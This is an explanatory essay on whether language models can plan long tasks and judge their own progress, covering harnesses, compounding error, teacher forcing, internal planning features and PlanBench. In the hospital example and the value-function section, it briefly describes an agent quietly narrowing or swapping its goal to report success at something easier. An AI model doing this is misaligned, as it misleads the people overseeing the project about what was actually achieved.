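# Long-horizon planning in language models: whether they can judge progress toward a goal

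## What pursuing a long goal requires of a language model

Long-horizon planning means pursuing a goal that lies many dependent steps away, so that nobody learns until late whether the effort has worked. Examples include reorganising a hospital ward and building a large piece of software. Whoever leads such a project has to carry out each step well, but also has to know which steps matter, how far the work has come, whether the latest result helped, and when to stop. Companies now give such work to language models, and a common claim is that the models can perform the steps but cannot judge their progress.

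A language model is a program that continues text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes it as a learned function that takes a context and returns an output. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The program does nothing between calls. In each call, it can use only its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the context it receives. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

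### From a model to an agent

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, acting through tools, receiving the result and acting again. The software around the model is the harness. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness loads the standing instructions and the list of tools, assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the model outputs a request for a tool, such as one to read a file or run a program, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. If the conversation is now longer than a set threshold, the harness compacts it into a shorter text. The loop then starts again. If the model outputs a final answer instead, the loop ends.

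In that design, the model alone decides when the work is finished. In other designs, the harness also helps determine this. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four elements that any harness must have: a loop, tools, context management, and control mechanisms, which include limits and verification. An agent may therefore stop at the right moment because the model correctly judged that the work was finished or because of a test written into the harness.

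*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the purpose of a harness as giving the model, at every step, context that includes everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This is hard to achieve in a long project, because to know what is relevant in month four, someone must already understand what remains to be done to reach the goal.

An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it saw, wrote and did during one run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the world the agent acted on. For example, an agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

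### Task length, context length and memory

A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, distinguishes three properties that the literature conflates. Horizon is a property of the task, defined as the number of sequential decisions between start and completion. Context length is a property of the model, and people often treat long-horizon tasks as a matter of how much text a model can hold. Memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information available at one point is still available later, whether in the context, an outside store or the weights.

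Context length, memory across sessions and task length can vary independently. A model with a short context window can work through a task of thousands of steps if a harness summarises the work along the way, though the summaries may omit a detail that a later step needs. A model with a very large window has no useful memory if every session starts blank. A system that remembers a user's preferences for years may never face a task longer than five minutes.

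An agent is more likely to fail at a longer task, even if the individual steps are no harder. If it gets each step right with probability 0.99, and one uncorrected error ruins the task, its probability of completing 100 steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. Chen and colleagues regard this model, which treats errors as independent, as a useful baseline, though real agents can do better or worse than it predicts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) measured the decline directly by lengthening tasks of the same kind in stages. In tasks that involved controlling a body in physical surroundings, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest versions to 41%, 26% and finally 7%, while Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 4%. Both models date from 2025, and agents can now complete much longer tasks, so these percentages are out of date. The formula no longer applies to an agent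 that notices and repairs its errors, but noticing them requires some idea of how the task is going.

### Four judgments, in one hospital

In a hypothetical hospital, 20% of patients are readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and management gives an agent six months to reduce that share to 16%. The agent can read records, write programs, draft documents and message staff, while people do the rest. The final result is not known until 30 days after the six months end, because a patient discharged on the last day could be readmitted at any point in that period.

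The agent first has to identify the subgoals, meaning the intermediate states that would help it reach the final goal, and work out how they depend on one another. A plausible list includes access to the records, a statistical model that predicts which patients will return, a new discharge routine, nurses with hours to carry it out, and ward leaders who agree to it. Working out the dependencies is harder than writing the list. The prediction model depends on the records, and it is useful only with the new routine, because ranking patients changes nothing until somebody treats the highest-ranked patients differently. The routine can be used without the model, since nurses could offer it to every patient.

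A language model pursuing a long goal must also judge how far the work has progressed. Suppose that after three months the records are coming in, the prediction model runs and a dashboard shows fresh scores every morning, but every patient still goes home exactly as before. The project is well advanced if progress is measured by finished items, but it has not yet changed anything for the patients.

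Judging whether a particular outcome has advanced the goal is harder, and research on hospital readmissions shows why. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for predicting which patients will return within thirty days, built from 19,890 discharges at a hospital in Taiwan in 2017 and tested on 21,081 from 2018. The model was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who returned above a random patient who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.816, while the hospital's existing rule for flagging patients scored 0.527. On these statistics alone, the model looks like a large improvement.

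The most informative item in the data was a label for planned admissions or discharges, and 74% of the stays with that label were followed by another within 30 days. Many of those returns may have been appointments, which no discharge routine should prevent, but the records did not show which ones. When the team removed the labelled stays and refitted the model, its performance score fell to 0.726. The model was hidden from clinicians, so nobody acted on its risk scores. Po and colleagues state that they did not test any effect on patients, and that ranking patients by risk does not identify who would benefit from a given kind of help. A risk score can also duplicate what hospital staff already know. *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions* compared staff forecasts for 359 patients with a standard risk index, and the senior physicians did somewhat better than the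 index, at 0.689 against 0.620.

So an accurate prediction model may add almost nothing to the project, and recognizing this requires combining statistics, clinical knowledge and management. An agent could answer questions well in each field and still miss it if it never applies all three to the same result.

There is reason to think that agreement from the staff is worth more, though it looks less impressive in a progress report. The Re-Engineered Discharge programme, or RED, has twelve components, including patient education, a check of medicines and follow-up care. *Implementation and adaptation of the Re-Engineered Discharge (RED) in five California hospitals* (Mitchell, Weigel and colleagues, 2017) reports that a randomised trial with 749 patients found that RED cut hospital use after discharge by 30%. The study followed five hospitals that had received two years of funding to adopt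 RED. Despite the trial evidence, only three kept it going after the implementation period. From interviews and group discussions with 64 people, Mitchell and colleagues concluded that committed leadership, a team drawn from several professions and the culture of the hospital made the difference. Five hospitals is a small sample, and people interviewed after the event may give explanations that are too tidy.

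Finally, the agent must judge whether to stop, continue or revise the goal. If the nurses refuse the routine in month three, the agent might negotiate, try a smaller version on one ward, or advise management to end the project and save the money. It might also narrow the goal to patients with heart failure, which could be a sensible response to what it has learned or a way of reporting success at something easier.

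### A number for progress

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, has an exact notion that fits the judgment of outcomes. A value function gives, for each state, the expected eventual success from there. For a project that either succeeds or fails, this is a probability:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = P(\text{eventual success} \mid \text{state } s,\ \text{policy } \pi)$$

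The state s is everything about the present situation that affects what can still happen, including the time and money left. The policy π is how whoever continues the project from that state will act. An outcome that takes the project from s to s′ advances the goal when V(s′) is greater than V(s), and the difference is the amount of progress.

If the hospital project starts with a 30% chance of success, V is 0.30. Finishing the prediction model alone would raise V to 0.31, while staff agreement to the new routine alone would raise it to 0.45. These numbers are invented, but expressing the earlier argument as probabilities makes it possible to check. Over many similar projects, those with staff agreement should succeed about 45% of the time.

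Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, apply the same idea to mathematical solutions written by a language model. The state is the problem together with the steps so far. To estimate its value, they have a model finish the solution several times from that point and count how often the final answer is right. A step's progress is the change it makes in the likelihood of a right answer. A correct step can therefore make no progress, as when the model restates the question. The hospital's prediction model is close to this kind of step.

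The value of a state also depends on who continues from it. Setlur and colleagues point out that a solver able to succeed from any step can't be used to tell which steps were good, because its chance of success is the same before and after each one. The staff's consent adds little to the chance of success of a hospital director who can impose the routine whenever she likes, but a consultant without authority depends on it almost entirely. An agent that estimates V for its own project therefore also has to estimate its own abilities.

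An agent that judges V well and follows a settled policy cannot expect its estimate to rise on average, so if good news would raise the estimate, bad news must lower it. Suppose V was 0.30 when the agent put the routine to the staff, the chance of agreement was one half, and agreement would raise V to 0.45. Refusal must then lower V to 0.15, because the two outcomes have to average 0.30. Progress reports that rise every week, in projects that fail as well as in those that succeed, are therefore not estimates of V.

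Much of the research uses simpler measures of progress. *ProCredit* (2026) defines progress as the share of acceptance checks that the current state passes. In its worked example, reading a list adds nothing, two correct changes pass one check each, and the final reward is still zero because a setting that should be off remains on. This measure is objective and easy to apply when the checks can be written in advance. But it counts every check equally, so on a six-item checklist for the hospital, the prediction model and the staff agreement would each be worth a sixth of the project, although the first moves V by 0.01 and the second by 0.15. Elapsed time is a worse measure. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) notes that some critical steps take moments while others take long and contribute little. It uses the proportion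 of steps completed instead, which also weighs all steps equally.

Outside mathematics, games and software, V, the estimated probability of success, rests largely on judgment and comparison with past cases, because nobody can restart a hospital project from month three a hundred times and count the successes. V alone also doesn't determine whether to stop. A project with a 5% chance of success may deserve another month if that month would take few resources and success would be very valuable. V also depends on which goal the agent is pursuing, so an agent that replaces "fewer readmissions" with "a validated prediction model" without saying so can bring its V close to 1 without helping any patients.

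### The claim in a weak and a strong form

The weak version of the claim is that today's language models judge progress poorly. The strong version is that their architecture gives them no basis for judging it, so better training or a better harness could at most hide this limitation. Arguments for the strong version start from how the models compute and what their training rewards.

The weak form can be tested empirically. A tester interrupts an agent at various points, asks how far the task has come or how likely success is, and compares the answers with the actual progress at that point and the final outcome. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) addresses this question directly. Success rates on long tasks are only indirect evidence, because an agent can finish a task without knowing how it was going, or correctly judge that it is about to fail. Any finding applies to the models tested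 and may not hold for later ones.

Poor results of this sort do not establish the strong form of the claim, because bad training or missing information would also produce them. Supporting the strong form would require either a failure that persists when the model has the relevant facts in its input and has been trained to judge progress, or a proof that networks of this type cannot compute what the judgment needs. A single model of the same architecture that judges progress well would count heavily against the strong form, at least for tasks like the ones in the test.

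*World Potential Model* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models, without special training as evaluators, recovered a substantial part of the true progress in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two simulated environments that an agent explores through text. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no basis for judging progress, though general knowledge helps more in such small worlds than in a less familiar place such as a hospital. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested models that score the progress of robots and other embodied agents, in tasks where the present view does not show how much has already happened. Models that read the entire history still lost track of progress. When given the right context, the same five models made errors 77 to 82% smaller. Much of the error therefore came from the context the models had, which suggests that they are not inherently unable to judge progress.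 But picking the relevant facts out of a long history is part of judging progress, and the models did that badly.

The harness complicates every such test. Anthropic observes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, whereas the strong form of the claim is about the model alone. Chen and colleagues believe that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete. They concede that there may be so many papers on harnesses only because changing software is cheaper than retraining a model, and they found no controlled comparison that separates the harness's contribution from the model's.

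## Whether the architecture can support planning and evaluation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, where the network combines it with information from earlier tokens. The output is a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The strong form of the claim is that something in this design prevents a model from planning far ahead or judging how a plan is going. Some defenders of this claim object to generating text one token at a time, or to the way developers train the network. Others point to parts they believe the network lacks.

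### Errors that compound

The best-known argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who presented it at a debate at New York University in March 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive means that the model takes its own earlier output as input. If each step fails with probability e, and nobody repairs the errors, the probability that all n steps succeed is

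$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

This is the calculation that gave 37% for 100 steps at an error rate of 1%. To find the length at which the chance of success drops to one half, set the expression equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)}$$

If each step has an independent probability e of error and any error makes the task fail, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps when e is 1% and 693 steps when e is 0.1%. For small e, this length is close to 0.69/e, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can work about ten times as long. For a 90% chance of success, the length falls to about 10 steps at 1% and 105 at 0.1%.

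In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite lesson from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes a model's score on single-question tests, but it multiplies the length of task the model can complete by ten. On this view, this is why models can seem to have stopped improving on short tests while the tasks they complete keep getting longer.

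The formula also makes assumptions that do not hold for many tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state it for a task with a single correct response, which the model must match token by token. A long sum has one correct answer, but a discharge letter can be written in many acceptable ways. The assumption that errors are never repaired matters even more. If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors without taking extra steps, its effective error rate falls from e to e(1 − c). With e at 1% and c at 90%, the effective rate is 0.1%, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. LeCun's argument therefore depends on how well agents notice their errors.

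Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn, it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Five of the seven models in the main test got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The errors became more frequent as the task went on, since a constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn.

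Part of the cause was the model's own record of earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues altered this record to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they also got worse when it did. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

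Thinking models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. This does not show that they noticed the errors. They may have ignored the earlier answers, since their written reasoning did not refer back to them. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn had limited benefit. The Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

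Keeping a running total is much simpler than a real project, but agents seem to fail in a similar way. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed trajectories that other researchers had annotated and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld. One type of error they counted was an agent misjudging its progress based on its own earlier outputs. These are rough estimates made by hand, and the researchers concede that the correctness of a step in such tasks is subjective. They also describe all their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers, which is a weaker claim than LeCun's.

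### Training that gives the answer away

The compounding argument assumes that a model has learned to predict each step fairly well. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether training on next-token prediction always achieves this. In this training, known as teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of a correct answer given all the correct tokens before it. It therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes, and it is shown the early decisions in a plan before it predicts the later ones.

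One example is a path-finding puzzle on a star-shaped map, with a start point in the middle and several arms, each a chain of numbered points. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to output the path between them. Only the first move requires a choice, because each arm then has only one way forward. A solver can easily find that move by starting at the goal and tracing the chain back to the middle.

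Teacher forcing makes this harder to learn. During training, the model always sees the correct previous point, so it can predict the next one by looking up a single connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from predicting the later points. Only the first move still provides a training signal, and to predict it the model must get the whole backward trace right. If the trace had five steps and each could be done in ten ways, only one of 100,000 combinations would work, and partly correct combinations would give no signal about which one.

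In the experiments, the models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random. With five arms, they were right about one time in five. When the researchers supplied a random first move, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, as one would expect if they had learned only the shortcut.

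These models were small, the largest being GPT-2, and the result is now dated, but it still helps identify the cause of the failure. Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in the same way. Transformers solved the puzzle when trained to write the path backwards from the goal. The architecture could therefore represent and learn the solution, and the problem was the order in which training presented the answer. Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training worked only on some of the easier maps, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that this remedy did not work consistently. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the failure to compounding error, in which a model that never learned the early decision gets it wrong in use and must then continue from a position it never saw in training.

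Written records of projects may hide decisions in a similar way. A report on the hospital project might state that the team first won over the ward leaders and then introduced the new routine. When a model is trained to predict the second half of that sentence, the decision that mattered is already in the first half, which the model is given. It is unclear whether this does much harm in training on ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar conjecture about novels and say that it would be hard to test.

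### A fixed amount of computation per token

A transformer uses the same number of layers to produce each token, whether the token completes a familiar phrase or gives the result of a long calculation. Each layer can do many things in parallel but can only build on the results of the layers below it. A problem that needs more sequential steps than the layers can carry out cannot be solved in one pass. Judging a project can easily be such a problem. If the project needs nurses' consent, for example, the value of that consent depends on what the nurses would then do, which depends on the staffing, which depends on the budget.

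A model gets around this limit by writing out its reasoning. Each intermediate result it writes becomes part of its input, and the next pass can start from there. A thousand tokens of reasoning give the model a thousand sequential passes, so serial computation grows with the length of the text.

The running-total task shows how much reasoning before answering helps. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words in a single turn and asked for the sum. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at as few as four additions, while R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100. Of the thinking models they tested, GPT-5 went furthest, with 2,176 additions at an accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the comparison between answering directly and reasoning first is still relevant. It also matters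 that the extra computation is sequential. When the researchers had a Gemma 3 model answer many times in parallel and took the majority answer, using about as many tokens as written reasoning would, it improved only slightly.

Adding numbers is not an ideal test, because in theory a network of fixed depth could add a whole list in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with chains of matrix multiplications. Theorists generally believe that no network of fixed depth can multiply chains of arbitrary length. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they did much better with it.

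The limit on computation per token applies to a single pass, and a model can use many passes before it answers. If it has to state the hospital project's chance of success in its very next token, its answer may well be a guess. But it can first work through what happens if the nurses refuse or the director steps in, and then give a number. These extra steps make such a judgment possible, but they don't ensure that it is good, because the model still has to select which possibilities are worth working through.

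### Whether planning needs its own module

In 2022 LeCun proposed an architecture that divides planning among separate components. A world model predicts the state that would follow from an action. A cost module scores predicted states, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost. In the hospital, one possible sequence might be to approach the ward leaders before the nurses. The world model would predict how each group would react, and the cost module would compare the outcomes, much as the value function V does. An ordinary language model has no component for any of these tasks. LeCun still held in 2026 that such models would not by themselves lead to human-level intelligence.

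A related objection concerns hierarchical planning, or planning on several levels at once. To reduce hospital readmissions, an agent may need to win the nurses' agreement, which requires arranging a meeting, which requires finding a free room. A planner has to think about the upper levels without settling every detail below them, and has to know which level to revise when something fails. If the room is taken, the agent needs another room, but if the nurses refuse, it may need another plan. Critics say that AI research has not solved this problem in general and that making language models larger does nothing to solve it.

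These arguments show that a language model has no designated planner, but that does not rule out planning, because training can produce functions that nobody designed. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites research on transformers trained on the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. Researchers changed what the networks did by altering that representation. The paper also cites work that found learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. A board game has few rules and a definite winner, so these results provide little evidence about settings such as hospitals, but they do count against the general claim that a network needs a separate world model to represent the state of a world.

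A language model can plan hierarchically, writing a broad plan first and filling in the details later, because ordinary language has words for goals at every level. The quality of these plans has to be tested. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that language models need external planners to be reliable.

A better reason for separate parts is independence. If one network both writes a plan and scores it, the same false belief can spoil both the plan and the score. A separate evaluator might avoid this if it had learned from different evidence. But the evaluator could itself be a transformer, trained to output a value instead of text, so this argument concerns system design and gives no reason to think that transformers cannot evaluate.

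### The pull of the usual answer

McBride's *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026), written for scholars of business strategy, attributes the problem to what the network learns from its data. Training gives the most weight to frequent patterns, and token selection then favours likely tokens. A model is therefore good at expressing the consensus on a subject and poor at anything that goes against it. McBride ranks long-range planning among the harder strategic tasks because it requires a causal theory of a situation that no text has described.

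A language model's tendency to produce the usual continuation might distort its judgment of progress. If most project reports treat a working prediction model as a milestone, the language model would also praise the one in the hospital, even though it has changed nothing for patients. The article cites a 2023 experiment that shows this tendency. Language models could decode messages in which each letter was shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a common code on the internet, but failed when the shift was two or eight places, although the rule is the same.

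The article's figures on planning only weakly support its conclusion about architecture. It reports that classical planning programs solve 90 to 100% of formal planning problems and language models 20 to 60%, and that the best models of 2025 reached 50 to 65% on planning tasks posed in language. These figures are taken from other studies and cover models from 2025 or earlier. The article also lists "GPT-4.2" among the leading models, though OpenAI is not known to have released a model by that name. One of its own comparisons also weakens its thesis. Language models scored about 45% in 2020 and about 72% in 2025 on a test of finding the best explanation for some observations, compared with 96% for people. Scores should not have risen so far while the architecture stayed much the same if the architecture had set the limit.

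The argument also omits that a model predicts what is likely given its context, so a sentence that almost never occurs can be the most likely one when the right facts precede it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides a small, clear example. Models from the Qwen-3 family were given sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". "A" is much more common in English than "an", and the smallest models always chose "a", as a model relying only on frequency would. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. To choose correctly, a model must have some information about the noun before it writes the article.

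### Plans inside the network

Correct output does not show how a model produced it, so researchers also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can extract patterns from these numbers, called features, that correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyme. They can then suppress or strengthen a feature to see whether the output changes.

In 2025 a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completed rhyming couplets. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The team then inserted a different planned word in a sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases the model ended its line with that word, and it often built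 a new sentence that led up to it. The intervention worked only at the line break. The team found features for planned words in about half the poems it examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the method misses some plans.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning. The internal representation must cause the model to produce the planned word, and it must also shape the words before it so that the planned word fits. In the accountant example, the largest model met both conditions. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the model less likely to write "an", and strengthening such features in cases where models had failed made the right article more likely. The evidence from couplets was weaker. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line switched the final rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models, but the words leading up to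 it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had. Even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several tokens ahead.

They suggest teacher forcing as a reason. During training, a model that fails to plan for "an" is still given the correct article before it predicts the next word. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes this help because the model has to continue from whatever it wrote, which may put more pressure on it to plan. If that is right, planning ability depends on the training method as well as on size.

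Ma and Rui's experiments show that a model may not use information that can be read from its activations. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. Probes at the line break of a couplet could predict the coming rhyme in large models from all three families tested, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. If a model used the information stored there, its rhyme should change. In Gemma-3-27B, it did in up to 63% of samples. In every other model, including Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models instead took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it. The main test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is uncertain (95% interval 48 to 78%), but the difference between the models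 is large.

A probe can therefore find information that the model never uses. It can even predict a future output when the model has no plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only counts by twos (0, 2, 4, 6), so its next several outputs are easy to predict.

### From planned words to expected success

Planning a rhyme means planning about eight words ahead, and it does not involve estimating how likely the plan is to work. Evidence that a model tracks how close it is to a solution would be more relevant to whether it can judge progress. The way thinking models finish their reasoning gives some indirect evidence on this.

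*DyCon* (2026) measured how early the correct answer first appears in a model's written reasoning, using a second model as the judge. The median was 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model. The paper treats much of the remaining reasoning as potentially redundant and calls it overthinking. Some of it may instead be useful checking, since a model can reach the right answer without knowing that it is right, and a solver who gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct has good reason to check it. Either way, these models did not stop as soon as they had the answer.

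A model's reasoning seems to contain some information about when to stop. According to *Stop Spinning Wheels* (2025), reasoning usually reaches a point of completion, after which further text uses up computation and can end in a loop. One can look for that point by questioning the model after every sentence, or by tracking the probability it gives to the token that ends its reasoning, but the paper finds neither method both efficient and precise. Its own method detects the point from patterns in the reasoning and stops the model there, which saved tokens without loss of accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions. An outside rule could thus be a better guide to when the work was done than the model's own behaviour, at least on short problems with definite answers.

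The lesson of the rhyme experiments matters even more here. A probe that could predict from an agent's activations whether the hospital project would succeed might only be detecting that the task was hard or that error messages had accumulated. The activations could contain that information without it affecting what the agent did. To show that the agent used an estimate of success, researchers would have to change the estimate inside the network and see whether the agent then gave up, asked for help or tried another approach.

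### The transformer alone and the system around it

Some of these arguments apply only to the transformer, while others apply to the whole agent, including its memory, its tools and sometimes a verifier. The limit on computation per token applies to a single pass through the transformer, and even a simple loop that feeds the model its own reasoning gets around it. The objection about missing modules also applies only to the network, since a harness can add a simulator, a planning program or a second model as evaluator. The model's tendency to give the usual answer comes from its weights and persists in any system, although tools can weaken it by supplying facts about the specific case.

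How much errors compound depends on the share of them that the whole system catches. A good verifier can even make up for a failure to plan. In the star-shaped puzzle, the models could follow any arm to its end but could not tell which one to take. Suppose a program checked whether each path ended at the goal and, if it didn't, sent the model back to try another arm. Together they would solve a five-arm map in at most five attempts, even though the model would be no better at looking ahead.

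This remedy requires that each attempt takes few resources and can be checked quickly. Neither is true of the hospital project, so the system has to rely on the model's own judgment or the staff's. The quality of the model's judgment therefore still matters for work of this kind.

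## Breaking a goal into steps and relating them

In the star-shaped puzzle, the first choice determined the outcome. But most goals consist of several conditions that must all hold at the end, and working toward one can help or hinder another. Automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, studies such goals in a form where a program can check every answer. Many tests of whether language models can plan come from this field.

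### What a planning problem contains

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) defines a planning problem by its domain, its initial state and its goal. A state is a set of facts, such as that block A is on the table. The domain lists the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can be carried out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is also a set of facts. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the goal holds after the last action. Researchers usually write such problems in a formal notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that a validator program can check any plan.

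The field's best-known example is Blocksworld. Blocks stand on a table or on one another, and a hand can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, or unstack it from another block, only if the hand is empty and the block has nothing on top. It can then put the block on the table or stack it on another block that has nothing on top.

In a case planning researchers call the Sussman anomaly, block C stands on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. An agent that tries to get A on B first unstacks C, puts it on the table, picks up A and stacks it on B. To put B on C, it must then undo this step by taking A off B. Putting B on C first is no better, because C still stands on A and the agent has to move both blocks to free A. The shortest plan takes six actions and works on both conditions together: unstack C, put it on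 the table, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B.

Counting finished subgoals is a poor measure of progress here. Once C is on the table, neither condition holds, but four more actions would complete the goal. If the agent then stacks A on B, half the subgoals are finished by this count, but the agent needs six more actions, as many as at the start.

### PlanBench and the LLM-Modulo proposal

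Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built PlanBench because earlier tests used everyday tasks, where nobody could tell whether a model was planning or recalling a plan from its training text. Their prompts give the rules of a domain, a solved example and a new problem. The expanded benchmark has about 26,000 prompts, based on Blocksworld and a domain about transporting packages. Depending on the prompt, the model has to produce a plan, judge whether a given plan would work, predict what state it would lead to, or change it after an unexpected event.

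The team also made disguised versions that replace the names of actions and objects with misleading words or random strings. The logical structure stays the same, so a program that searches through states is unaffected, but a model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks should do much worse.

GPT-4 and an earlier GPT-3 model did poorly at writing plans. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes early results on standard problems as near chance, with a complete collapse when names were disguised. Even a plan counted as a success could include unnecessary actions. In one printed example, GPT-4 wrote a valid six-action plan, but two of the actions, lifting a red block off a blue one and putting it on the table, brought the goal no nearer.

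Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan and external critics check it. Some critics are programs that test whether the plan is valid, and others can judge softer qualities such as style. If a critic finds a fault, the system adds the criticism to the prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out. If the validity checker is sound, every plan the critics accept is valid, even if the model is unreliable.

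Whether a plan ever leaves the loop still depends on the model. If each attempt is valid with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one valid plan in k attempts is

$$P(\text{valid plan within } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a valid plan, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one valid plan, and 22 attempts give 90%. Useful criticism should improve these odds, because it raises the chance of success from one attempt to the next. More attempts don't help if the model cannot find any valid plan, since each one then has no chance of success.

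Later work supports dividing the labour between the model and a planner. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), the model translates a problem into PDDL and an external planner tries to solve it, returning feedback when something is wrong. On problems with 40 objects, the feedback raised the planner's success from about 9% to about 42%. *PDDLCoder* (2026) also has the model write the formal problem and leaves the search to a planner. It solved 89.6% of its test problems, while two methods in which the model wrote the plan itself solved 74.5% and 69.8%. Two older translation methods solved only 45.3% and 34.9%, often because the model referred to actions or facts it had never defined. The planner therefore helps only if the model describes the problem correctly.

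### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

OpenAI's thinking model o1, released in 2024, did much better than its predecessors when the team behind PlanBench tested it. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple acknowledge this gain and ask how far it extends. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's thinking model R1 with its non-thinking counterpart V3.

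On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the thinking models and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. Near that size, the thinking models began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their output limits. Giving them the solution procedure made no real difference.

Much of the dispute concerns two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

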